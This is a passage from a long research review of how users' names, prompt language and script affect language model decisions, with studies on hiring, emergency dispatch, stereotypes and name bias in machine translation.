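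Ignoring the name isn't neutral either. That policy gives Ashley and Anthony the same response, but the response fails every teacher, and more of the Ashleys are teachers. As a result, only 40% of the Ashleys get what they wanted, compared with 90% of the Anthonys. An audit that compared only the outputs would find no name effect.

The third row resembles what ChatGPT did, with the split for Ashley rounded to even. It captures less than a third of the possible gain, because an even split is right half the time whatever the user meant. The results with "5" and "some" are another reason not to defend the ECE gap as personalisation. If the model were using the name to help the user, such a small change in wording should not stop it.

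Offering both subjects is the best policy here, although it makes the answer longer. A chatbot could also ask which subject the user means, or use a fact the user has chosen to provide. ChatGPT's Memory can hold details other than a name, and the fact that a user teaches four-year-olds would indicate the right subject far better than the fact that she is called Ashley. There is therefore little reason to use a name whenever the model can easily get better information.

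The case for tailoring responses to a user's name is stronger for requests with no right answer, where a wrong guess does little harm. A user called Ashley might enjoy a bedtime story with a heroine, and can ask for a different one if not. But the benefit depends on what users want. OpenAI's study and Pawar and colleagues' study measured how responses change with a name, not whether users prefer the change, and a change in the expected direction could please one person and annoy another. A direct test would let users choose between answers written with and without their name, and report the preferences of people who fit the usual assumptions separately from those who don't.

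The argument for ignoring the name is much stronger when a wrong guess has serious consequences or is hard to notice, as with a salary figure or career advice. The user may never discover that a different name would have led to a higher number, so they cannot correct the mistake.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) proposes that companies deploying general-purpose AI should disclose information about their users and how they personalise answers, and should evaluate fairness at several levels. For an individual user, disclosure could be as simple as a sentence at the start of the answer. If ChatGPT wrote that it had taken ECE to mean early childhood education, an engineer called Ashley would see the mistake and could correct it in her next message, though she still wouldn't know that her name had caused it.

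## Keeping the name and changing the prompt language

Most of the experiments described so far used English prompts, even when the names came from elsewhere. A company that works in Dutch or Korean can rely on their results only if the effect of a name transfers, meaning that it stays much the same when the language of the prompt changes. A test of transfer keeps the names and the task the same and changes only the language. Studies in one other language don't do this, because their names and jobs differ from those in the English audits. For example, *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) uses 40 German and Turkish names for German résumés, and *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* covers Japanese résumés.

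### Direction and size

An effect can transfer in direction, in size, or in both. Direction transfers if the same names have the advantage in both languages and the cases keep the same order when ranked by how much they favour a name. Size transfers if the gaps are about the same size in both languages. In this invented example, each number is the gap in points between name A and name B.

| Decision | Language 1 | Language 2 | Language 3 |
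|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Job | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Visa | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Flat | −2 | −1 | 4 |
| Average | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average size, ignoring the sign | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In language 2, every gap is half as large as in language 1, but the direction and order are the same. In language 3, the averages match those in language 1, but the order is reversed, giving a rank correlation of −1. An audit that reported only averages would show no difference between languages 1 and 3.

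Random error also lowers the correlation between languages, even when an effect transfers perfectly. In the standard model of measurement error,

r_observed = r_true × √(R₁ × R₂)

where *R₁* and *R₂* are the correlations between two runs of the same test within each language. If both are 0.6, perfect transfer produces an observed correlation of only 0.6. Researchers therefore need to repeat the test in each language before they can blame the language for a low correlation.

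Changing the prompt language can also raise or lower all the scores without changing the gaps between groups. *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate people from 34 Chinese regions for warmth and competence, in Chinese and in English. One model, GLM-5.2, gave lower average scores in English, by 0.47 for warmth and 0.74 for competence. But it ranked the regions similarly in both languages, with rank correlations of 0.75 and 0.83, and no model had a correlation below 0.75. The prompts stated the region, so this is evidence about region labels rather than names.

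Most of these experiments use translated prompts, which have the same content in each language but can sound unnatural. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) instead uses Reddit posts written in English, Spanish, French and German. The posts differ in content as well as language, so the comparison does not isolate an effect of language, a limitation noted in the paper.

### The same decisions in English and Dutch

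The most direct evidence on ordinary names comes from *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025). The study used 70 written requests, such as applications for a mortgage or a work visa, each with arguments for and against. Claude 3 translated the requests into Dutch, and a reviewer checked the translations. The researchers then asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now outdated, to answer "yes" or "no" to each request, and recorded the probability of "yes".

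Each applicant had one of six backgrounds: European-American, African-American, Mexican, Dutch, Turkish or Moroccan. Each combination of background, gender and age appeared in five versions, one that stated the background and gender outright and four that used names suggesting them. The study also used several sets of instructions and a second task, summarising the requests, which brought the total to 327,600 prompts.

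The table gives the gap in the average probability of "yes" between the most and least favoured backgrounds, in percentage points. The last column gives the rank correlation between the English and Dutch orderings of the six backgrounds, calculated from the same averages.

| Model and signal | Gap in English | Gap in Dutch | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, labels | 4.4 | 5.6 | 0.83 |
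| GPT-3.5, names | 2.3 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, labels | 2.6 | 3.7 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o, names | 1.3 | 2.5 | 0.14 |

Labels produced larger gaps than names in both languages, and the gaps were somewhat larger in Dutch. Huijzer and Chen conclude that the patterns of bias were broadly similar in the two languages. This fits the results with labels, where African-American applicants did best in every condition, but not GPT-4o's results with names, where the order of the backgrounds in one language was only weakly related to the order in the other. The correlations between languages are rough because there are only six backgrounds. Calculating them from the regression coefficients instead of the averages gives 0.83 for GPT-3.5 with names and 0.26 for GPT-4o.

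In GPT-4o, Dutch names raised the log-odds of "yes" by 0.134 in English and lowered them by 0.118 in Dutch, compared with European-American names. These effects would change a 50% chance of approval to 53% in English and 47% in Dutch. The names with the lowest average were European-American in English and Dutch in Dutch, so the model may have slightly disfavoured names from the local majority. If so, the effect depends on how a name relates to the prompt language, and a list of names favoured in English would be misleading in Dutch.

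This explanation needs a better test. The paper uses only four names for each background and gender, all chosen by GPT-4o, and does not directly test whether the language changed the effect. Its tables also contradict each other on gender and age. On gender, the regression shows an advantage for applicants described as women, while the averages over all requests show a disadvantage.

In the paper, GPT-4o's gap between backgrounds with labels reached 19.5 points in Dutch, compared with 10.2 in English. These figures leave out requests that the model almost always approved or rejected, so the Dutch figure covers 10 requests and the English figure 18. Some of the difference may therefore come from which requests were included.

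Huijzer and Chen also added instructions meant to reduce bias. The most effective one combined rules about equal treatment, the role of an unbiased expert and a step-by-step procedure. It reduced the largest gap between groups by about 27% on average across both models, both languages and both kinds of signal. Across all the instructions, the average reduction was 14.6% with labels and 8.9% with names. In English, every instruction reduced GPT-4o's gaps, but some did not help GPT-3.5. They plot the results for each language but give averages only for the two together, so the size of the benefit in Dutch is unclear.

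In the summaries, background and gender had no significant effect in either language.

### Emergency calls in English and Mandarin

*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent models on transcripts of emergency calls. The models rated each call on a five-level scale, from no police response to an immediate specialised one. The calls came in 15 pairs, and the two calls in each pair differed in one detail about a person. Each model rated every call 30 times in English and 30 times in Mandarin.

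The average gap within a pair, ignoring its sign, was 0.133 levels in English and 0.128 in Mandarin. The near-equality conceals differences between the three kinds of detail:

| Detail | Average gap, English | Average gap, Mandarin | Correlation between languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious appearance | 0.210 | 0.176 | 0.56 |
| Gender | 0.079 | 0.154 | 0.30 |
| Race | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.45 |

When Guey and colleagues averaged over the models, 9 of the 15 pairs had gaps in the same direction in both languages, 3 had gaps in opposite directions, and 3 had no gap in either. If the direction were random, 9 or more of the 12 pairs with gaps would match about 7% of the time, so this count alone is weak evidence of transfer. The three correlations, which use every model separately, are stronger evidence, and all are significantly above zero. The change is mostly in which language has the larger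 gap, although the paper describes bias as inverting across languages.

This study is mainly evidence about explicit descriptions, because names played only a small part in it. The detail indicating religion was either Islamic dress or a Muslim name, and the results don't separate the two. For gender, a person in the call was either male or female. For race, the caller either described the suspect as a Black man or gave no description.

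The setting changed along with the language, because the interpreter who produced the Mandarin transcripts replaced the locations and street names with Chinese ones. A caller who mentions a Black man gives different information in a Chinese city than in an American one, which could explain part of the smaller gap for race. Testing the Chinese setting in English as well would separate the effect of language from the effect of setting.

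As in hiring and medicine, the details mattered most when the case was unclear. The gaps averaged 0.015 levels for calls about violence in progress and 0.207 for ambiguous calls, such as a report of someone loitering.

### Gender stereotypes and human baselines

A gap of the same size could be ordinary in one country and extreme in another, so Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026, *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*) compared models with people. They told six models that they had decided to hire a "Candidate A", gave only the candidate's sex, and had the models fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about that person. The human figures come from people in each country who answered the same items about themselves.

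The largest differences were in emotionality, which covers fearfulness, anxiety, dependence and sentimentality. The table gives the effect sizes, and positive numbers mean higher scores for women. The human figures are for the United States, South Korea, Japan and Hong Kong.

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.98 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
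| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

All the models rated women as more emotional in all four languages, but the size of the effect varied. Compared with English, Korean prompts increased Claude's effect by more than a third and almost halved GPT-5.2's.

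Choi and colleagues emphasise that Claude's effect in Korean was five times the Korean human figure, and describe a general amplification when American models work in other languages. Much of this amplification arises because the Korean human figure is so low. GPT-5.2's effect was much smaller in Korean than in English, but it was 2.3 times the human figure in Korean and 1.8 times in English.

The effect sizes for people and models are also hard to compare. Both are the difference between women and men divided by a standard deviation, but for people the standard deviation measures variation between individuals, while for a model it measures variation between repeated answers to the same prompt. Suppose women score 0.3 points higher than men. If the standard deviation is 0.6, the effect size is 0.5, but if it is 0.15, the effect size is 2. A model whose answers vary little will therefore look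 more prejudiced than a more varied population with the same average difference. The researchers report that the main pattern held when they calculated the effect size in other ways, but they acknowledge that the models and the people were not performing the same task.

A model can produce similar totals in two languages but different stereotypes. The researchers ranked the 16 emotionality items by the gap between women and men, and the average rank correlation between languages was 0.44. For Claude, it was 0.83 between English and Japanese but 0.26 between English and Korean. Low correlations are less informative for HyperCLOVA X because its gaps were so small that chance could determine much of the ranking.

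The only signal in this experiment was an explicit statement of sex. A version with names would have to account for how clearly each name indicates gender, which may differ between Korean and English names.

### Factual questions

When a question has one correct answer, a name seems to make little difference in any language. In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) embedded 1,742 facts in short scenes. In one, a named person travels to a country on business, and the model has to identify the official language for the paperwork. Nine open models answered in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

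The researchers compared invented names that appear in none of the corpora they searched with 50 common names from each language. Real names raised accuracy in some combinations of model and language and lowered it in others, without a consistent pattern. In a second test, they put names from all five languages into the English questions, using Latin letters. The results for the largest model in each family are typical:

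| Model | English names | Arabic | Japanese | Korean | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 79.7% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 80.0% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 8B | 80.1% | 79.9% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.7% | 77.8% | 78.5% | 78.1% | 77.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the origin of a name has no systematic effect. Accuracy was lowest, or tied for lowest, with Arabic names in six of the nine models, which is weak evidence of an effect. But on average it was only 0.4 points lower than with English names, a difference that would rarely matter in practice.

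These results show that an unfamiliar name doesn't generally make these models worse at using what they learned in training. The results are compatible with the evidence of name effects in hiring or advice, because here the country in the scene determines the answer and the model doesn't need to infer anything from the name.

### Well-known people

Names of well-known people are a separate case. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measures whether models can connect a person's name to what that person did. For 240 names, switching the prompts from English to Chinese changed the recognition rate by at most 0.04 in any group, including groups with Chinese names.

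An earlier version of that test showed a sizeable advantage for Chinese names in Chinese prompts. It awarded points for each detail mentioned, and the models' answers in Chinese were longer and so scored higher. A multilingual audit that counts words or details in free text could have the same problem.

In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) inserted the names of 984 politicians, and of countries and companies, into sentences in English, Russian and Chinese. Sixteen open models then made judgements such as whether a text was positive or negative about the person named. The rest of the text already determined the right answer. Left-wing politicians received better results than right-wing ones in all three languages. Chinese and Russian names on average scored lower in their own language than in English.

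The average size of the bias was 0.203 in English, 0.085 in Chinese and 0.088 in Russian. This doesn't necessarily mean that names shifted the answers more in English. For every sentence, the researchers converted each name's score into

δ = (s − μ) / σ

where *s* is the score with that name, and *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation over all names. They then averaged *δ* over about 1,000 sentences per task. Dividing by *σ* puts the spread between names on the same scale in every sentence. The average is therefore large when a name does well or badly consistently, and small when its position varies from sentence to sentence. The lower figures for Chinese and Russian may mean that the effects were less consistent there, not weaker.

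### The names models invent

Models also choose names themselves, and these choices show how far their preferences are shared between languages. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, collected stories from 20 models in four languages. These were the most common character names when the prompt gave no instructions about naming:

| Rank | English | Spanish | French | German |
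|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elara (18.0%) | Leo (9.2%) | Leo (16.6%) | Elias (10.0%) |
| 2 | Tiber (12.3%) | Elara (5.3%) | Elara (7.1%) | Elara (8.4%) |
| 3 | Leo (7.5%) | Elias (5.0%) | Lea (6.6%) | Lina (5.7%) |
| 4 | Elias (4.8%) | Luna (4.4%) | Elias (6.4%) | Lena (5.3%) |
| 5 | Maya (4.5%) | Ana (3.1%) | Lila (2.6%) | Leo (4.8%) |

Elara, Elias and Leo are among the five most common names in all four languages, but the lists diverge further down. The average overlap between two languages' lists of the 50 most common names, measured as the number of shared names divided by the number of distinct names across both lists, was 0.094, which corresponds to about nine shared names.

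Popularity among real people doesn't explain the favourites. Leo was also the most popular name in the French birth register, but it accounted for 0.7% of births and 16.6% of the characters. Whether a favourite persists across languages depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite preferred Elias in all four languages, while Gemma 3's favourite, Tiber, was largely confined to English. Mozo Quesada and colleagues studied which names the models choose, so their results don't show how a model would treat an applicant called Elias.

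A local name is also a superficial sign of local knowledge, because a model can call a character Mateo in a Spanish story and otherwise write the story it would have written in English. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026), a study of stories in English, French and Chinese, found that hiding the names and translating cultural details made it much harder to recognise a story's original language.

### South Asian, African and other European languages

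Research on Indian languages has mostly used labels, and the results conflict. *BharatBBQ* (2025) translated BBQ-style questions into seven Indian languages, with more than 49,000 examples per language, and found significantly more bias in these languages than in English. *AmchiBias* (2026) found less caste bias in Konkani, a language of Goa, than in English. Its score is the percentage of cases in which a model prefers the stereotypical version of a sentence, so 50% means no preference. All five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% on caste in English, but three of them scored 51.5%, 43.6% and 44.6% in Konkani.

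Poor command of a language could contribute to both results. A model that barely understands Konkani will choose between two sentences almost at random, so its score will be close to 50%, which looks like fairness. In a question-answering test, the same weakness causes more wrong answers, which can raise a BBQ bias score. Multilingual audits should therefore report how well each model does the task in each language when no social group is involved.

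Studies of African names have tested the origin of the name more than the language of the prompt. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) included Zulu and Twi names, but mainly in English résumés for American jobs. *Insidious by Design* (2026) had four models write stories about characters with South African names. Black African names led to stories set in townships or on the edges of cities, while the models treated Jo-Anne Mitchell as white by default. Repeating the experiment with prompts in isiZulu, where a Zulu name is ordinary, would show whether the setting comes from the name alone or from its contrast with the prompt language.

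Current models can recognise what a name suggests outside English, at least in Dutch. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) tested models' associations with Straattaal, a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in multi-ethnic neighbourhoods. The models linked it to names that suggest a migration background, and linked standard Dutch to other names. The link was minimal in Qwen3-30B and strongest in models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1. Stating the ethnic categories and language varieties made it stronger. These word associations don't show that a model would treat an applicant differently.

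### Why an effect might transfer or change

One explanation for transfer is that a model stores some of its associations in a form that doesn't depend on the language. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) found evidence for this with questions such as whether George or Sergey is a common name "here". Models often chose the American option when asked in Russian, but did much better when asked in English and told that the user lived in Russia. This difference was usually more than 10 percentage points across seven models, four languages other than English and several kinds of question.

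The researchers then looked for the missing knowledge inside one model, Gemma 2 9B. They calculated

v = average of h with cultural context − average of h without it

where *h* is the model's internal vector at the end of the prompt. Adding a multiple of *v* during processing made the answers more local. A vector calculated in one language also worked in others, and a vector from questions about names also helped with questions about cities. Veselovsky and colleagues did not test how models judge people, but associations stored in this way would be expected to keep their direction when the language changes. The results for politicians and for the 34 Chinese regions fit this account.

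Differences between the texts in each language could have the opposite effect, since the same name can appear in different contexts in Dutch and English. This would explain why Dutch names changed direction in GPT-4o and why most invented names are not shared between languages. *AmchiBias* suggests a similar cause for its caste results, because people writing in Konkani use their own caste terms, such as "Bamon" for Brahmin. Both explanations can be true of the same model if widely discussed groups and people keep their associations across languages while those of ordinary names depend more on the text in each language.

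A third possibility is that post-training reduces bias more in English than in other languages because developers do most of it in English. OpenAI's study of ChatGPT found far fewer gender stereotypes after reinforcement learning, but it covered mainly English conversations. If this explanation is right, gaps should keep their direction in other languages but be larger. The Dutch results with labels, *BharatBBQ* and the gender results for emergency calls fit that prediction. The race results for emergency calls don't, and neither do GPT-5.2's smaller gender gaps in Korean, Japanese and Chinese. Mostly English post-training may still matter, but it can't be the whole explanation.

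Comparing models before and after post-training, in two languages, would test whether post-training causes the difference between the languages. If it does, the gaps should be similar in both languages beforehand and shrink more in English afterwards. Elbouanani and colleagues compared base and instruction-tuned models and report that the instruction-tuned ones varied less between languages. However, the paper gives the same two figures, 0.346 and 0.432, for this variation and for the overall size of the bias, so at least one of the comparisons is probably misreported. The study also used politicians' names, and no published study appears to have run this comparison with ordinary names.

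## Writing the name in another script or translating it

The tests in the previous section changed the language around a name, but in practice the name often changes too. A Thai employer keeps names in Thai letters, an airline needs the same names in Latin letters, and translation software may misspell a name or give the person the wrong gender.

### One name, three strings

Somchai is a common Thai man's name. The table shows it in three scripts, with one way a tokenizer might split each version.

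| Script | Spelling | Characters | Bytes | Possible tokens | Other meanings of the parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latin | Somchai | 7 | 7 | Som + chai | "chai" is also a kind of tea |
| Thai | สมชาย | 5 | 15 | สม + ชาย | "suitable" and "male" |
| Chinese | 颂猜 | 2 | 6 | 颂 + 猜 | "praise" and "guess" |

These splits are illustrations, because every tokenizer has its own vocabulary. A tokenizer built mostly from English text may lack the Thai syllables and need up to 15 tokens, one per byte. But the three spellings normally have no token in common, so the model starts from different vectors and has to learn from its training data that they represent the same name. Text that gives more than one spelling of a name, such as an encyclopedia article, is probably common for politicians and rare for everyone else.

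Changing the script can also remove information. The Chinese given names 伟 ("great", usually a man's name) and 薇 (a plant, usually a woman's) both become Wei in Latin letters. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) tested software that infers gender from names against records of 4.5 million scientists, and found that it did much worse on East Asian names in Latin letters than on Western ones. An audit that finds no gender gap for romanised Chinese names may therefore have used names that no longer indicate gender.

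In the other direction, writing a foreign name in Chinese adds information, because the writer has to choose characters, which have meanings. *Tower of Babel in Cross-Cultural Communication* (2026), a study of Americans asking Chinese social media users for Chinese names, notes that one foreign name can have several Chinese forms that suggest different identities. A result for one Chinese form of Emily might not hold for another.

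### Nine ethnic groups in three scripts

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI*, extended their earlier English-only study to other languages and scripts. They tested GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 on 45,000 names from nine ethnic groups, including Chinese, Thai, Russian, Iranian, White, Black and Hispanic names. Names in the English prompts were in Latin letters. Names in the Chinese and Thai prompts were in either Latin letters or the script of the prompt, so a Russian name in a Thai prompt could appear in Thai letters. For each name, the models predicted a mathematics score and rated the person's authenticity, which the researchers used as a measure of warmth. They collected 20 responses per name (five combinations of language and script, two judgements and two models), or 900,000 in total.

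DeepSeek ranked the groups by mathematics score in almost the same order in every condition, with a rank correlation of at least 0.90 between any two. Chinese names always came first, followed by Russian names, and White, Hispanic and Black names were at the bottom. An English audit would have predicted this order in Thai. The order was stable but still unfair to Black names, which had a penalty of more than seven points, the largest for any group on either measure.

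GPT's mathematics ranking of the names depended more on the script of the name than on the language of the prompt. The three conditions with Latin letters correlated with each other at 0.94 and the two with local scripts at 0.97, but the average correlation between a Latin condition and a local one was 0.66. In Thai prompts, Chinese names ranked sixth when written in Thai letters and first in Latin letters. With Latin names, switching the prompt from English to Thai or Chinese hardly changed the ranking. A multilingual audit that kept every name in Latin letters would therefore have missed most of the change in GPT's ranking.

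Authenticity ratings were less stable in both models. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo plotted them against the mathematics scores, which puts each group in one of four quadrants. The table shows where Thai names fall.

| Prompt | Script of the name | GPT: mathematics / authenticity | DeepSeek: mathematics / authenticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | low / low | low / low |
| Chinese | Latin | low / low | low / low |
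| Chinese | Chinese | low / low | high / low |
| Thai | Latin | low / low | low / high |
| Thai | Thai | low / high | high / high |

Ratings for other groups changed less. GPT rated White names high on both measures in all five conditions, and DeepSeek did the same for Chinese names. Both models tended to rate Russian names high on mathematics but low on authenticity.

### How far the order reverses

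According to the paper's abstract, rankings in other scripts are "sometimes inversely correlated" with those in Latin script. With nine groups, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − Σd²/120

where *d* is the number of places a group moves. Suppose that one group rises from sixth to first and the five groups above it each drop one place. Then Σd² is 25 + 5 = 30 and *ρ* is 0.75, so the move of Chinese names in Thai prompts could account for much of the drop in GPT's mathematics correlation.

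That correlation is never negative for mathematics scores. GPT's 0.66 is an average over six pairs of conditions, but none of the six can be negative. Conditions that agree closely with each other must have similar correlations with a third, so given the 0.94 and the 0.97, a single negative value would pull the average below about 0.4.

Any inverse order must therefore be in the authenticity ratings. The clearest reversal there is in Thai prompts, where GPT ranked Thai names ninth in Latin letters and first in Thai letters. If the other eight groups kept their order, *ρ* would still be 0.40. A negative *ρ* would require several groups to change places, and the paper's text does not quote one. The paper shows that changing the script can reverse one group's position, which is serious for the people in that group, but it does not show that the whole ranking reverses.

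Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo also write that language and script can move the same person from the best quadrant to the worst. In DeepSeek's results, Thai names make this move between Thai and English prompts, but those prompts differ in both language and script. Changing only the script in Thai prompts lowers the names' mathematics position from high to low. This change may be small, because DeepSeek's mathematics rankings correlate at 0.90 or more, which means Thai names can have moved by at most three places.

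The paper attributes the difference between the models partly to their origins, one American and one Chinese. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only one model from each country, so any other difference between them could also be the cause. Both models are now outdated.

The prompts also contained little besides the name, and names tend to matter most in such prompts. Nobody has shown that GPT would reorder the same groups if it could read the students' work. Many of the names came from the rosters of academic and music competitions, whose participants are often well off. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo expect this to affect all groups equally, but a competitor from a poor country may be further above the local average than one from a rich country.

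### Why the script might matter

Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest, but did not test, that a model uses the script as a clue to the cultural context. Thai letters might lead it to respond as if the setting were a school in Thailand, where a Chinese name means something different than it does in an American school.

Two papers offer indirect evidence that the script a name is written in could affect a model's output, though neither tested personal names. In *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025), models invented languages and named them. The languages' names looked Slavic or Central Asian when the language used Cyrillic letters, Afghan or Persian when it used Arabic letters, and like something from a fantasy novel when it used Latin letters. Script can also suggest a person's religion. *Not Truly Multilingual* (2026) tested models that read images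 and text on the same Punjabi content in two scripts, one associated with Sikhs and the other with Muslims, and accuracy differed by up to 16%. A Punjabi name written in either script could carry that religious association.

A second explanation is that the model no longer recognises which group each name is associated with. Names that Americans associate with Black or White families may look equally foreign in Thai letters, and their scores would then converge. Researchers could check this by asking the model to identify the group associated with each name in each script. They could test the first explanation by stating in every prompt that the student attends school in Bangkok. If the script affects the scores by suggesting a place, this should make the orders for Latin and Thai letters more alike.

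Tokenization is a third possibility. *Camellia* (2025), a test of cultural bias in Asian languages, measured the share of each model's vocabulary that contains characters from a given script. Models with more such tokens tended to have lower bias scores, most clearly in Chinese, Japanese and Korean, where Qwen did better than Llama. But Qwen and Llama were also trained on different texts, so the vocabulary may not be the cause.

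### The same name in two kinds of Chinese characters

Chinese allows a cleaner test, because Mainland China uses simplified characters and Taiwan uses traditional ones. The surname Chen is 陈 in simplified characters and 陳 in traditional ones, with the same sound and meaning. In *Characterizing Bias*, Lyu, Kang and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models lists of ten Mainland and ten Taiwanese names in random order and asked them to pick the employee whose name suggested the best qualifications. Most models picked Taiwanese names more often, whether the prompt was in English, simplified Chinese or traditional Chinese. Matching the names by popularity made little difference.

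The researchers then repeated the test with three women's names, each written in both simplified and traditional characters. This time, most models preferred the simplified versions. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Baichuan-2 and Breeze did so in all three prompt languages, and only Qwen-1.5 consistently preferred the traditional ones.

Lyu and colleagues count differences in script among the causes of the original preference for Taiwanese names, but their result suggests otherwise. If most models favour simplified characters when the name is the same, the script should have counted against the Taiwanese names, so the preference for them must come from the names themselves. The models may favour particular characters. Qwen-1.5 and Baichuan-2 sometimes explained their choices, and used words like "talented" more often for Taiwanese names.

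They also suspect tokenization, since most of the models need more tokens for a name in traditional characters. But token counts do not predict the models' choices well. Breeze preferred names in simplified characters although it needs more tokens for them, and Qwen-1.5 preferred the traditional versions, which generally take more tokens.

Lyu and colleagues also tested only three different names, which is too few to establish a general preference for one script, even though they ran the test 8,000 times. Their results do show that changing the characters alone can alter a model's choice.

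Older evidence suggests that not every measure of bias is sensitive to how native a name looks. *Gender Bias in Masked Language Models for Multiple Languages* (2022) replaced English names written in Japanese or Russian script with native names in translated sentences. The gender bias scores of early models hardly changed, and the direction of the bias stayed the same. However, this test changed the names and kept the script, the opposite of what Lyu and colleagues did.

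### When a translator needs the name

An ideal model would usually ignore the name in hiring or medicine, but a translator often cannot. In "Gloria is the developer", the German for "developer" is "Entwicklerin" if Gloria is a woman and "Entwickler" if Gloria is a man, and the name is the only clue in the English sentence. Saunders and Olsen (2023), in *Gender, names and other mysteries*, point out that such sentences are widespread, although most research on gender in translation has focused on sentences with an explicit marker such as "she".

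In *Measuring and Mitigating Name Biases in Neural Machine Translation*, Wang, Rubinstein and Cohn (2022) tested translation software that predates today's chatbots. They inserted 100 men's and 100 women's first names into up to 30 English sentences and checked the gender of one noun in each German or French translation. They first removed any sentence in which "he" and "she" produced the same form of the noun, because some systems always translated words like "teacher" with the feminine form.

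If every translation uses either the masculine or the feminine form, the name effect is

P(feminine | woman's name) − P(feminine | man's name) = A_w + A_m − 1

where *A_w* and *A_m* are the shares of correct forms for women's and men's names. In this task, a perfect system has a name effect of 1, or 100 percentage points. These are some of the results for first names, with the name effect calculated from them:

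| System | Men correct | Women correct | Name effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service B, French | 96% | 89% | 85 points |
| Online service A, German | 98% | 84% | 82 points |
| Online service C, German | 99% | 58% | 57 points |
| Research system with little training data, German | 100% | 0% | 0 points |

The last system was perfect on men's names because it used the masculine for everyone. High accuracy on men's names is therefore not evidence that a system recognises them as male. Systems trained on more text generally did better with women's names, and full names worked better than first names alone.

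Names also affected the tone of translations into Chinese. The English word "sensational" can be praise or criticism. One online service translated it with a word meaning "startling" when the speech was James's and "appalling" when it was Alice's. Wang and colleagues measured this effect using 30 ambiguous sentences and the names of celebrities. In that service, the share of positive translations ranged from 47% for the least favoured celebrity to 67% for the most favoured. The averages for men and women were similar, so the Alice example does not reflect a general bias against women. The results for celebrities also do not show how much an ordinary name would matter.

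### Names that come back changed

Translation software can also get the name itself wrong. Sandoval, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *A Rose by Any Other Name would not Smell as Sweet*, translated English sentences into Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Chinese and back again, then checked whether the original name reappeared exactly. They chose first names from New York birth records using

W = log [P(name | group) / P(name | everyone else)]

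and kept those with a score of at least 2. In total, 934 names in 16 sentences, translated through four languages by three systems, made 179,328 round trips.

Sandoval and colleagues compared the odds that a name was translated correctly with the odds for White men's names. The odds ratio was 0.59 for Black women's names, 0.69 for Hispanic women's and 0.97 for Asian women's. They conclude that Black women's names are mistranslated about 41% more often, but 0.59 means that the odds of a correct translation are 41% lower, which is a different quantity. In a typical case, their model implies that about 80% of White men's names and 70% of Black women's names are translated correctly, so the error rate rises from about 20% to 30%. The paper's introduction gives the ratios as 0.69 for Black women and 0.62 for Hispanic women, but these include only the extra effect of combining race and gender,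 not the separate effect of each.

The most common error was a variant spelling, such as Hanna for Hannah. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because Russian or Arabic letters do not show which English spelling the name had. Other errors produced a different name (Brielle became Preel) or an ordinary word. "Pleased to meet you Amiyah" came back from Russian as "I'm happy to meet you mom", and a software engineer called Miracle became "the miracle".

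The round-trip test could not show which direction caused an error. Errors in the two directions could also cancel out, so the true error rate is at least as high as the measured one. Sandoval and colleagues did not investigate what caused the gap between groups. Rare names and unusual spellings probably contributed, because a name with a more common variant is harder to match exactly.

### Language models as translators

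Recent tests show that language models still favour masculine forms when the source text doesn't indicate gender. *ConGA* (2026), a set of guidelines for marking gender in translations, found this in two systems translating from English. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5, found the same tendency in translations from Basque into languages with grammatical gender. It also tested personal names in translations from English and found no consistent direction.

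The default could combine with a name that indicates gender only weakly. If a model weighed the evidence in the way probability theory prescribes, then

odds of feminine = odds without a clue × P(name | woman) / P(name | man)

In *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026), language models chose the masculine about 85% of the time when the sentence gave no clue to gender. Models further trained to follow instructions used the feminine more often, in about 25% of cases. The table applies the formula to both starting points.

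| How common the name is among women, compared with men | Feminine, starting from 15% | Feminine, starting from 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 15% | 25% |
| 4 times as common | 41% | 57% |
| 100 times as common | 95% | 97% |

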